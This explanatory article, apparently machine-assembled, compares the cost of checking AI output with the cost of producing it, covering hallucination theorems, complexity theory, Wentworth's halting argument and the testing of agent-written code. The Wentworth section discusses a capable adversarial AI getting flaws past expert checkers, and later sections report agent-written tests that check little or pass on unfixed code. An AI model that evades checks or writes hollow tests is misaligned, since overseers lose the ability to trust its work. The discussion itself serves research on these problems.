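# The cost of verifying AI output compared with the cost of generating it

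## What is being compared when checking is called cheaper or dearer than producing?

Generation cost is the money, computing or time it takes to produce a claim or a piece of work. Verification cost is what it takes to find out, to a stated level of confidence, whether that claim or work is right. The two have always differed, but artificial intelligence has widened the gap. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes an essay, a piece of software or a medical explanation in seconds, often for a few cents. Checking the result may take a person a second, an afternoon or ten years. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the human capacity to check has replaced intelligence as the limit on economic growth. Whether checking is the bottleneck depends first on what the word "cheaper" compares, and then on the kind of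 claim.

### Why fluent text can be false

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that this text isn't labeled true or false, so the model sees only examples of fluent language and approximates their overall pattern. Large models rarely get spelling or matching brackets wrong, because these follow consistent rules. A person's birthday follows no rule, so if the training text mentions it once or never, the model can learn from the pattern that the answer should be a day and a month, but not which day and month.

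In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Their mathematical analysis implies that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained on that text should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong before any further training. Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors, called hallucinations. But most tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

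Models have improved on this, but unevenly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. In the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the lowest rate was 4%, for one version of Google's Gemini 4, and the next lowest was 11%, for another version of the same model. The highest share of questions any model answered correctly was 68%. Web search and internal filters also help, though *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article on how to study hallucinations, notes that false output persists with both in place.

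The results for everyday questions are milder. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff annotated the answers to 22 of them by hand. Many answers were accurate, according to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Among other errors, the chatbots presented old figures as current and stated rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A reader who doesn't already know the rule can't spot an error like that from the wording.

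The wording of an answer may even mislead users. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar gave 477 people a supposed health assistant that supplied false information, including the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Participants found the falsehoods more credible when the chatbot wrote in a conversational style. When the site offered an optional button for checking the answer, slightly more than half of the participants did not use it, even though checking took only a click.

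### What goes into a verification cost

Generation cost is mostly easy to read off a bill. Verification cost has at least five parts, and they behave differently.

Computing cost is the simplest to compare. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) measured the cost of having a model check every step of a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software over many steps. When the agent's own model did the checking, a run cost 3.0 to 3.9 times as much as an unchecked one, because the method involves generating candidate steps as well as reading them. Using a small separate model as the checker reduced this to 2.1 to 2.3 times.

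Expert time is harder to cut. To judge a scientific paper, a reader has to identify its central claims, find the evidence for each, recover assumptions the author may never have written down, and check whether the evidence supports the claims. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, points out that every checker has to repeat this work. Each reader must rebuild from the prose an argument that the author organised only once.

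A checker also needs evidence, and obtaining it can cost more than reasoning about it. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of generating and checking false or misleading news-style articles written by seven language models. An average article cost 1.45 US cents to generate and 17.86 cents to fact-check with an AI agent that searched the web, about twelve times as much. Web search fees made up nearly two-thirds of the cost of checking. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for the most expensive model to 169 for the cheapest, almost entirely because generation costs varied from 0.13 to 4.34 cents, while checking costs stayed between about 15 and 22 cents. Such a ratio can therefore rise sharply without checking becoming more expensive.

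Checking can also involve feedback delay, the time that must pass before anyone can see whether a claim was right. Money buys computing and, within limits, expert hours, but it does little to shorten a five-year wait for patient outcomes. Some tests also do harm. For example, the direct way to learn whether a double dose of a drug is safe is to give people a double dose.

These comparisons all depend on how sure the checker has to be. Huang and colleagues' project also rates checking effort on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 means a reader could debunk the article within a minute and 5 means the article contains several claims that need an expert, some of which may be impossible to verify. Their agent could search only public web pages and could not settle claims at the top of that scale. The 17.86 cents is therefore the average price of an attempt, including attempts that ended without a verdict.

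Quick checks can often show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples from physics and biology. A checker can quickly reject a proposed solution to a physics problem if it breaks a conservation law, but a solution that respects the law may still be wrong. Similarly, a candidate reading frame, a stretch of DNA that a cell could translate into protein, can pass several quick checks and fail only under a longer scan. The quick checks are enough for someone who only wants to weed out obvious failures, but someone who has to rely on the answer needs the longer scan.

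### Finding, asserting and checking

People who call checking cheaper than producing, and people who call it dearer, are often making different comparisons.

One comparison is between checking an answer and finding a correct one, and checking usually takes less work. A sudoku may take half an hour to solve and a minute to check. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives a far more extreme example. Given only the product of two 1000-digit prime numbers, finding the primes is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second. Solutions to many differential equations (equations that relate a quantity to its own rate of change) are also easier to check than to find. A solution may come from a lucky guess, and substituting it into the equation shows whether it works.

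The other comparison is between checking claims and producing plausible ones. A model can write an essay containing forty factual claims in seconds, but someone has to look up all forty to check it. In this comparison, producing usually takes less work than checking.

Both comparisons can apply to the same task. Writing down two long numbers and claiming they are the prime factors takes almost no work. Checking the claim takes slightly more, and finding the real factors takes vastly more than either. The order is the same for the essay, but the gaps differ. Producing plausible text takes almost no work, while checking it takes a lot. Writing an essay in which every statement is right takes roughly as much work as checking one, since a careful writer has to check the statements along the way. Kalai and colleagues prove a related statistical result, that generating valid text is in some sense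 harder than judging whether a given text is valid, because a generator implicitly has to make that judgement about each candidate. Their theorem concerns error rates rather than money or hours, but it is consistent with correct writing taking at least as much work as checking.

Checking can take more work than producing when the producer has evidence that the checker lacks. A witness can say who was in the room without investigating, but a stranger might need months to confirm it.

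Language models have reduced the effort of asserting most of all. Ma argues that a plausible scientific paper used to require expertise, data and months of labour, and that these requirements acted as a rough filter against unreliable work. Asserting a result used to take much of the effort of finding it. Models have also made finding easier in many fields, but a person who receives an answer cannot tell from its price whether the model found it or merely asserted it.

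*NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery through AI, analyzes the case where every candidate needs a check. If generating a candidate costs *c* and checking it costs *v* on average, a budget *B* covers *B*/(*c* + *v*) candidates. When *v* is much larger than *c*, that is close to *B*/*v*, and the generation cost hardly matters. At Huang and colleagues' average costs, $100 would pay for writing and checking about 518 articles. If writing were free, the number would rise only to about 560, whereas halving the cost of a check would raise it to about 963.

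The less reliable a generator is, the more generating and checking each right answer takes. If one candidate in ten is right, each right answer takes on average ten generations and ten checks. That would be fine for sudoku grids, which are easy to check, and Cook observes that unreliable AI is acceptable in general where checking its output is far easier than producing a solution. If each check were a clinical trial, running ten for every right answer would be far too expensive.

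### Wei's three cases

The best-known sorting of tasks along these lines is in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a July 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei.

Some tasks take much less work to verify than to solve. Wei's examples include sudoku and crossword puzzles, as well as the code behind a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Another is BrowseComp, a set of test questions that may require a search through hundreds of websites but whose answers are quick to confirm. Other tasks take about as much work to verify as to solve. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often means doing the addition again, and following somebody else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. Still other tasks take more work to verify, such as writing an essay that must be fact-checked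 or proposing a new diet. A diet such as "eat only bison and broccoli" takes a moment to propose and years to test on a general population.

Wei compares checking the puzzles with *solving* them, but compares checking the diet with *proposing* it. If the diet were also compared with solving, it would not look unusual, because nobody has found a beneficial diet until somebody has done the years of testing. Checking the diet still takes far more work than checking the sudoku, whichever comparison is used.

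The Instagram example holds only at a layperson's level of confidence. A visitor can see that photographs load, but not whether the site leaks private messages or whether another engineer could maintain the code. Some coding tests now apply a stricter standard. FrontierCode 2.0, which Artificial Analysis runs, grades 132 tasks on whether the maintainer of a real software project would accept the change. Software also appears in two of Wei's three cases, which suggests that the effort of verification can vary within a field. Wei adds that preparing tests or answer keys in advance can make a task easier to verify, and proposes a "verifier's law", which states that the easier a task is to check, the more easily AI learns it.

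### Brandolini's law

In the essay, Wei cites Brandolini's law, or the bullshit asymmetry principle, which holds that refuting bullshit takes about ten times as much energy as producing it. The Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini stated it publicly in January 2013. According to the blog post *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), he had just read *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book on quick and deliberate judgement, and then watched the journalist Marco Travaglio and the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi attack each other on a television talk show. The law spread after somebody posted a photograph of Brandolini's presentation at a conference in May 2014. Climate Home News' *Climate scientists urged to fight back against ‘bullshit’* reports that the British researcher Philip Williamson quoted it in the journal *Nature* while urging fellow scientists to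 answer falsehoods online.

Brandolini's law is a rule of thumb, with no measurement behind its "order of magnitude" and no unit for its "energy". Effectiviology's *Brandolini's Law* treats it as a general observation that is sometimes wrong, and offers a weaker version, which is preferable: refuting bullshit *often* takes more energy than creating it. Huang and colleagues' average of about twelve to one is close to Brandolini's figure, but the same data contain ratios of 3.6 and 169, so the match is probably luck. The law also covers only refutation. One false statement is enough to show that an essay contains an error, while confirming the whole essay requires checking every statement in it.

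### Six kinds of claim

The costs below are order-of-magnitude estimates for the kind of check a careful user might want, and checking an individual claim can cost far more or less. The proof assistant in the second row is software, such as Lean, that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language.

| Kind of claim | Check available | Rough cost | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
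| Code | Run the program on tests; read it | Seconds to minutes of computing per run; hours of a programmer's time to write good tests or read closely | Inputs that no test covers; whether the program does what its user needs |
| Formal proof | Run a proof assistant | Seconds to hours of computing, once a formal proof exists | Whether the formal statement means what the informal claim meant |
| Citation | Find the source and read the passage | About a minute to see whether it exists; minutes to hours to see whether it supports the claim | Whether the source itself is right |
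| Medical | Run a clinical trial, or consult earlier trials and indirect signs such as blood tests | Hours to read earlier trials; years, large sums and some risk to participants for a new one | Effects on other kinds of patient and over longer periods |
| Historical | Compare the claim with surviving documents and objects | Hours to months of expert time, sometimes in distant archives | Anything that nobody recorded, or whose records are lost |
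| Strategic | Ask experts now; watch the outcome later | Hours for an opinion; months to decades for the outcome | What would have happened under a different choice |

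## When is checking provably easier than finding, and when is it not?

There is a short proof that checking is easier than finding in one artificial case. Suppose a coin is hidden in one of a million closed boxes. Finding it takes about half a million openings on average, and cleverness doesn't help, because a closed box gives no clue to its contents. Checking a claim that the coin is in a particular box takes one opening. Most real problems contain clues, such as the printed numbers in a sudoku grid, which narrow down the rest. A clever method may exploit these clues, so a proof that finding is hard has to rule out every clever method. Theorists have been looking for such a proof since the early 1970s.

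### Certificates and the class NP

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, uses Facebook to illustrate the difference between finding an answer and checking one. The task is to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and with three billion users the number of groups has more than 2,200 digits. To check a proposed list of 300 names, however, a computer only has to look up 44,850 pairs of people. The list is a certificate, meaning extra material supplied with an answer that makes the answer quick to check.

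NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers all have certificates like this. More precisely, a problem is in NP if some checking program accepts at least one certificate whenever the answer is yes and accepts none whenever the answer is no. The certificate's length and the program's running time must also show polynomial growth, which means they grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. Trying every group of friends takes far longer, because the number of groups rises very quickly as the groups get bigger.

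The class P contains the problems that a program can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, since the checking program can ignore the certificate and work out the answer itself. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, which would mean that every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find.

Much of the research concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle made up of a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. Each condition mentions at most three variables, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the question is whether some setting of the variables meets all the conditions. A setting that works is its own certificate, because a computer can check it against each condition. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would yield one for every problem in NP.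 The same is true of the Facebook problem and tens of thousands of others, so either all of them have fast methods or none does.

### Where P versus NP stands

Whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026. Fortnow, writing in Computational Complexity, believes that they differ but doesn't expect to live to see a proof, by a person or a machine. A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including those nobody has thought of, and he sees no good way to do that. A reader called Patrick replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, so being sure it will fail is like being sure that people would fail after centuries of trying.

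Patrick's caution looks reasonable given what happened that autumn. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT takes exponential time, meaning roughly that each added variable multiplies the work by some fixed factor. Cook notes that the best known methods still take more than polynomial time. In November the same two companies proved that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, differ. Theorists had regarded this result as a warm-up for the P versus NP question since the late 1970s. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) gives a running estimate of the chance that P and NP differ, which fell from 97% to 95% after the October result and rose to 96% after the November one. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) also reports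 rumours of AI results too dangerous to publish.

Settling whether P equals NP might change less in practice than these stakes suggest. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, or P could differ from NP while existing software handles most of the cases people care about. The October result shows how large the gap between theory and practice can be. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's new algorithm just does exhaustive search until the input reaches 2 to the power 131,071 variables and clauses (the conditions in the puzzle), which is more than any computer's memory could hold.

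### RSA-896

Factoring large numbers is an everyday example, since much of the encryption on the internet relies on it being hard. The security company RSA published the RSA challenge numbers, each the product of two large primes, so that people could test how hard they are to factor. On September 19, 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored one of them, RSA-896, with help from the company's model Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the 270-digit number and its two 135-digit factors.

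The record for the largest challenge number publicly factored had stood at 829 bits (binary digits) since 2020, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Then AI agents adapted existing open-source factoring software to run on idle graphics processors, and the record was broken twice in 16 days, ending at 896 bits.

Checking the factors takes one multiplication, which a sceptic can do without access to Claude or any opinion about its reliability. The method taught in school needs 135 × 135 = 18,225 single-digit products, which a computer finishes in an instant. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, which ends in 391, as RSA-896 does. This would expose most careless errors, but only the full multiplication confirms the answer.

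Mathematicians believe that factoring a number is harder than checking its factors because decades of effort have produced no fast factoring method for ordinary computers, but nobody has proved that such a method can't exist.

### Freivalds' test

Some answers can be checked quickly without a certificate if the checker accepts a tiny chance of error. One example is the product of two square matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each entry in the product of *A* and *B* combines a row of *A* with a column of *B*. If the matrices are 1,000 by 1,000, each entry takes 1,000 multiplications, and there are a million entries, so the usual method takes a billion multiplications.

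Suppose a program returns a matrix *C* as the product of two matrices, *A* and *B*. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check *C* that is much faster than redoing the multiplication. The checker flips a coin for each column of *C* to make a list *r* of zeros and ones. It then multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *r*. A correct *C* always passes this test, so if the two results differ, *C* is wrong.

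Suppose *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns a matrix *C* with 51 in place of 50. With *r* = (0, 1), *Br* is (6, 8) and *A*(*Br*) is (22, 50), but *Cr* is (22, 51), so the check catches the error. It also catches the error with *r* = (1, 1), where the second entries are 93 and 94. With *r* = (1, 0) or (0, 0), the wrong entry is multiplied by 0, so the check misses it. The four choices of *r* are equally likely, so the check has a 1/2 chance of missing this error.

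A single trial misses a wrong *C* at most half the time, whatever the error. If *C* is wrong, at least one entry is off by some nonzero amount *d*. Suppose every coin has landed except the one that decides whether that entry's column counts. The difference between the two sides in that row is then some number if the last coin gives 0, and that number plus *d* if it gives 1. These can't both be zero, so at least one result of the last flip exposes the error.

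Each repeat of the trial with fresh coin flips halves the risk of missing an error, so after 20 trials the risk is at most 1 in 1,048,576. Each trial multiplies a grid by a list three times, at a million multiplications each, so 20 trials take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for redoing the work. The 60 million is an overestimate, since multiplying by 0 or 1 takes no real work. Faster ways of multiplying matrices need fewer than a billion, so how much work checking saves depends on the method, but the limit on missed errors is a theorem for exact arithmetic. Where computers round their numbers, the checker has to decide how large a difference counts as an error.

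The theorem also requires that the producer of *C* could not predict the coin flips. A producer who knew *r* in advance could choose a wrong *C* that passes the check for that *r*. As long as the checker flips the coins after receiving *C*, the same guarantee holds whether errors in *C* are deliberate or accidental.

### Claims that something does not exist

Now suppose the Facebook employee reports that no group of 300 mutual friends exists. It isn't obvious what the employee could hand over to prove it. If they listed every group that fails, the number of entries would have more than 2,200 digits. Another open question is whether every "no" answer to a problem in NP has a short certificate. Most theorists expect that some don't.

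Some claims of absence do have short certificates. For example, we can show that no pair of numbers satisfies both *x* + *y* = 2 and 2*x* + 2*y* = 5 by doubling the first equation and subtracting it from the second, which leaves 0 = 1. A claim that a large number is prime is also a claim of absence, since it means the number has no factors other than 1 and itself. In 1975, Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a short certificate. In both cases, mathematicians found structure that removes the need for a search.

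An important claim of absence about AI output is "This program has no flaw." A single input on which the program misbehaves disproves the claim, but confirming it requires covering every possible input. A program that reads two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years. A mathematical proof can sometimes cover all the inputs at once, and a proof assistant can check it, but somebody has to find the proof first.

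For some properties, no method can tell for every program whether the program has the property. The best-known is halting, which means that a program eventually stops instead of running forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936, in essence, that no procedure can decide halting for every program. If such a procedure *H* existed, a programmer could write a program *D* that reads the text of any program and uses *H* to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. *D* then runs forever if *H* outputs "halts" and stops if *H* outputs "runs forever". When *D* is given its own text, *H*'s output about *D* is wrong either way, so *H* can't exist.

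It is easier to certify that a program halts than that it runs forever. If a program halts, the number of steps it takes is a certificate, because a checker can run the program for that many steps and watch it stop, although the number may be too large for this to be practical. If a program runs forever, there may be no certificate of any length. If a system of certificates covered every such program, a computer could decide whether any given program halts by running it while trying every possible certificate in turn, which Turing proved impossible.

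### Wentworth's argument

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth uses halting as a counterexample to the claim that verification is generally easier than generation. Anybody can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no procedure can tell for every program whether it halts. Wentworth observes that people who have spent a lot of time on P versus NP often come away believing the general claim. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the theory supports only the much weaker claim that verification is easier than generation among problems where verification is easy.

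The argument matters to Wentworth because it affects what people might delegate to AI. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that his main disagreement with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, is that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth writes that if that were so, delegation would be workable in some deep and general way.

One objection from readers of the halting post is that the comparison is lopsided, because the producer picks a single program while the checker has to handle all of them. Most programs that are trivial to write are also trivial to check. A checker can approve them immediately with a rule as crude as "accept any program with no loops and no recursion" (where part of a program calls itself).

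A practical reply is to reject whatever isn't clearly good. One commenter compares the task to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, and perhaps a careful definition of "tall", but the customer can simply ask for a taller pile. Likewise, a customer who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back. Another commenter points out that many websites already work this way. They can't easily verify that a piece of HTML, the code behind web pages, is harmless, so they make users write in a simpler formatting language that can't do much damage. The drawback is that such a rule also rejects plenty of good work.

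Other commenters would ask for a proof along with the answer. In the halting example, the producer claims that the program halts but offers no support. The customer can reject the claim for that reason, and can also reject any support that is too hard to follow. One commenter argues more generally that if the checker accepts any valid form of proof for a yes-or-no question, checking never has to be harder than finding, because the checker can run the finder's own method and see whether it succeeds. The argument is correct, but it only sets an upper limit on the work of checking, and that limit may be very high.

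As a counterexample, one commenter prefers the product of two large primes to the halting problem. Multiplying the primes is easy, but confirming from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors is very hard. Here too, a producer who has kept the primes knows something that the checker doesn't, and can settle the matter by revealing them.

Another reply is that a person could have one AI system write the code and a second look for security holes in it. It is very hard to tell whether software has a security hole, but usually quite easy to confirm one that somebody has correctly pointed out. The commenter who suggests this looked at entries from a contest for C programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody showed them where to look. If the explanation is hard to follow, the second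 system can attack the program to show whether the hole is real.

### Adversaries and unnoticed failures

Defenders of Wentworth's post answered that these replies work best when nobody is trying to deceive the checker. An adversary looks for the cases that fool both the checking procedure and the person using it. Sending back borderline work is no help against a program that doesn't look borderline. They also suspect that everyday experience is a biased sample, because people mostly outsource the kinds of work they can check. Reviewing a scientific paper seems easier than writing one partly because nobody expects a reviewer to catch every mistake. If missing one carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. (The other side replied that if making one carried the death penalty, nobody would be competent to write papers either.)

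They also argued that the absence of known examples proves little, because if there were flaws people couldn't recognise even after somebody pointed them out, people would mostly fail to notice that such flaws existed. To get around this, the optimist in the exchange suggested that researchers could look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognise, and see how common each kind is. They could also ask experts to construct such flaws on purpose, or work in fields like software security, where an attack eventually settles whether a flaw exists.

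In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found an error. The case supports Wentworth's side because the error was hard to notice. It also supports the replies, since other mathematicians could confirm the error once Heawood had described it. However, Kempe was not trying to deceive anyone, so the case is weak evidence of how a capable adversary would fare.

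Another reader saw a problem with relying on critics. Suppose an AI system reports a flaw, a programmer fixes it, and the two repeat this until the system finds nothing more. The programmer then knows only that one critic found no more flaws. That doesn't prove the program is right, because the claim that no flaws remain is again a claim of absence. Fixing one flaw may also create another, much as making a medical test more sensitive can produce more false alarms.

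Wentworth is right about the general statement. Some properties are easy for a producer to satisfy but impossible for any procedure to check in every case, so nobody can infer from P versus NP that AI output will be easy to check. The replies show that a customer rarely has to solve the problem in that form. How much protection the replies offer depends on the rule for accepting work. A customer could accept only programs without loops or recursion, which halt no matter who wrote them, or only pairs of numbers that multiply to RSA-896. Such rules are safe against adversaries because they never accept a wrong answer, though they may reject many right ones. If the rule is instead that an expert read the work and it looked fine, the rejoinders about adversaries and unnoticed failures are serious objections. Complexity theory can't tell us how often a capable AI system could get a serious flaw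 past an expert who has another system's help, so we need experiments to find out.

Checking can be easier than finding without being easy. If a report takes a thousand hours to write and a hundred to check, a reader with only an afternoon still can't check it.

### Two theorems about language models

Two theorems from 2025 apply similar reasoning to language models. The one by Kalai and colleagues, from the paper with the birthday test, links how often a model writes errors to how well it can tell errors from valid statements. They imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. The model's own probabilities supply the answers. If there are *E* plausible errors, a statement counts as valid when the model would produce it with a probability above 1/*E*. With *V* for the number of valid statements,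 the theorem is:

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (share of quiz items misclassified) − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *δ* (delta) measures the model's miscalibration as the gap between the share of the training text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's output that does.

The model can make two kinds of mistake on the quiz. It may accept errors. If it accepts a tenth of them, it gives each of those a probability above 1/*E*, so together they make up more than a tenth of its output. It may also reject valid statements. If a tenth of the valid text falls below the threshold, then about a tenth of a calibrated model's output does too. Only a small part of that output can be valid, at most *V*/*E* of the total, because each of the *V* valid statements contributes at most 1/*E*. The rest is errors. Adding the two cases gives the formula. If a model misclassified 10% of the quiz and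 the two correction terms were 1% each, at least 18% of what it generated would be wrong.

The theorem assumes that every statement is either valid or an error and that the training text contains only valid ones. Its bound is weak unless plausible errors far outnumber valid statements and the model is close to calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model is roughly calibrated after its initial training on text, but later training can change that. A system that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no errors, which is consistent with the theorem because its output wouldn't resemble the training text. The quiz also uses random errors. An error designed to look right may be much harder to classify, and the theorem sets no limit on how much harder.

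Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, examine whether a program could learn to detect false output from examples. In their setup, the true statements form an unknown set, which is one of a numbered, possibly infinite list of candidates. The detector receives more and more true statements and can examine the language model's output. It succeeds if, from some point on, it is always right about whether the model produces falsehoods. They prove that this is exactly as hard as identifying the true set. Earlier work had shown that to be impossible for most collections of candidates when a learner receives only true examples, because a statement missing from the examples may be false or may just not have come up yet.

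If experts also supply false statements labelled as false, detection becomes possible for every countable collection. Both this result and the impossibility result allow the detector unlimited examples and time, so the possibility result doesn't show that detection is practical, or that anyone would know when the detector had become reliable. The impossibility result applies to a detector that learns only from true examples and the model's output. It doesn't rule out a checker that can look up a source, run a program or do an experiment.

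Karbasi and colleagues build on a 2024 result by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who showed that true examples alone are enough for *generating*. For any countable collection, a program can eventually produce an endless supply of new statements that are all valid. In this setting, then, generation is provably possible where detection is not. This is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' theorem, which shows that a model that is bad at telling valid statements from errors must also generate errors. Their model has to match the full range of its training text, including the birthdays that appear only once. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator can keep to statements that are sure to be valid, just as a programmer can write a program with no loops.

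## What does running a program show about whether it is right?

Code is easier to check than most of what a language model writes, because a computer can run it. A test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Large projects have thousands of tests, and repeating them takes little effort, so an AI agent can write a change, run the tests and try again many times before a person looks at the result. But each test shows only whether the code did what somebody expected on one input.

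### A function that passes its tests

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that finds the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value once the numbers are in order, or the point halfway between the two middle values if the list has an even number of entries. The model writes this in Python:

```
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
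```

Suppose a model writes a function to find the median of a list. The function sorts the list and returns the entry halfway along. The model also supplies three tests, which check that the median of 3, 1, 2 is 2, the median of 5 alone is 5, and the median of 9, 4, 4, 7, 1 is 4. All three pass. But given 1, 2, 3, 4, the function returns 3, when the median is 2.5. The tests didn't reveal this error because every list in them has an odd length.

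Programmers often judge tests by their coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. Here the first test alone gives 100% coverage. Programmers can use coverage to find untested lines, but even at 100% the tests may have missed inputs that matter.

A fourth test might not help if the same model writes it, since a model that miscalculates the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 as 3 can write a test that expects 3. Osmani (2026) warns in *Agentic Verification* that an agent's test may repeat the agent's misunderstanding. One remedy Osmani recommends is property-based testing, in which a programmer states a rule that should hold for every input and a tool generates thousands of inputs to try to break it. For example, reversing the sign of every number in a list should reverse the sign of the median. The function breaks this rule because it returns 3 for 1, 2, 3, 4 but −2 for −1, −2, −3,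 −4, and a tool that tried random lists would find the error almost at once. However, the rule would not catch a function that returned the average instead of the median, since reversing the sign of every number also reverses the sign of the average.

Random tests also help estimate how often a program fails. If it fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* random inputs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a thousand inputs, this chance falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.3%. A thousand passes are therefore good evidence that the program fails on fewer than about three inputs in a thousand. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about three million passes. The estimate holds only if the test inputs resemble the ones people will use. A shop that always enters twelve monthly totals would get a wrong median from the function nearly every time.

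### Tests that agents write

Agents now write many of the tests as well as the code. A useful test contains an assertion, a line that compares the actual result with the expected one. Without an assertion, a test passes unless the code crashes. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik (2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found that 80.2% had only weak checks of the result or no explicit check. Banik classified the changes by syntax, so the method may miss a check elsewhere in the same file. However, *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes earlier research in which AI-written tests had more assertions than human-written ones and improved coverage by about as much.

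Running a new test on the old code is a simple way to check the test. If it passes both before and after a fix, it can't show that the fix worked. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) applied this check to performance fixes that agents had written and projects had accepted. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the unfixed code. This is partly to be expected, because a change that only makes code faster should not alter its results, but those tests provided no evidence of any speed-up. Of 30 accepted fixes, 18 met the paper's standard for a real improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached.

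### What a passed test leaves out

Even good tests of the median function would leave other questions open. Python already includes a median function, so a maintainer (someone who looks after a project's code) might reject a second one as unnecessary. Correcting the function could also break other code. If another part of the program uses the result to look up an entry in the list, it will work with 3 but fail with 2.5, which isn't in the list. The person who asked for the median may also have needed the average instead, for instance to calculate the total payroll by multiplying it by the number of employees. In that case the specification, the statement of what the program should do, was wrong, and tests based on it would reject the right program. Writing the specification in a formal language makes it possible to check code against it for every input, but the specification could still be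 wrong.

Security is especially hard to test because an attacker chooses the inputs and can search for a single one that fails. The estimate from random testing therefore gives no protection against attack. curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, has thousands of tests and an estimated thirty billion installations. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that one release fixed 18 security flaws, including one that could let someone bypass authentication and had been in the code since March 2001.

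A program can pass all of another program's tests and still share that program's flaws. In November 2026 a group that had used AI agents to rewrite curl in the programming language Rust put the cost at $8,600. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, notes in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that the agents could keep revising the code until it passed curl's own tests. By that November he had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl for the year. A language like Rust, which prevents certain memory errors, would probably have avoided 14 of them. The other 67 were mistakes a programmer can make in any language.

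### Would the maintainers accept it?

In March 2026 the AI evaluation organisation METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept AI-written changes that pass automated tests. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The rest already pass and should continue to, so they catch changes that break something else.

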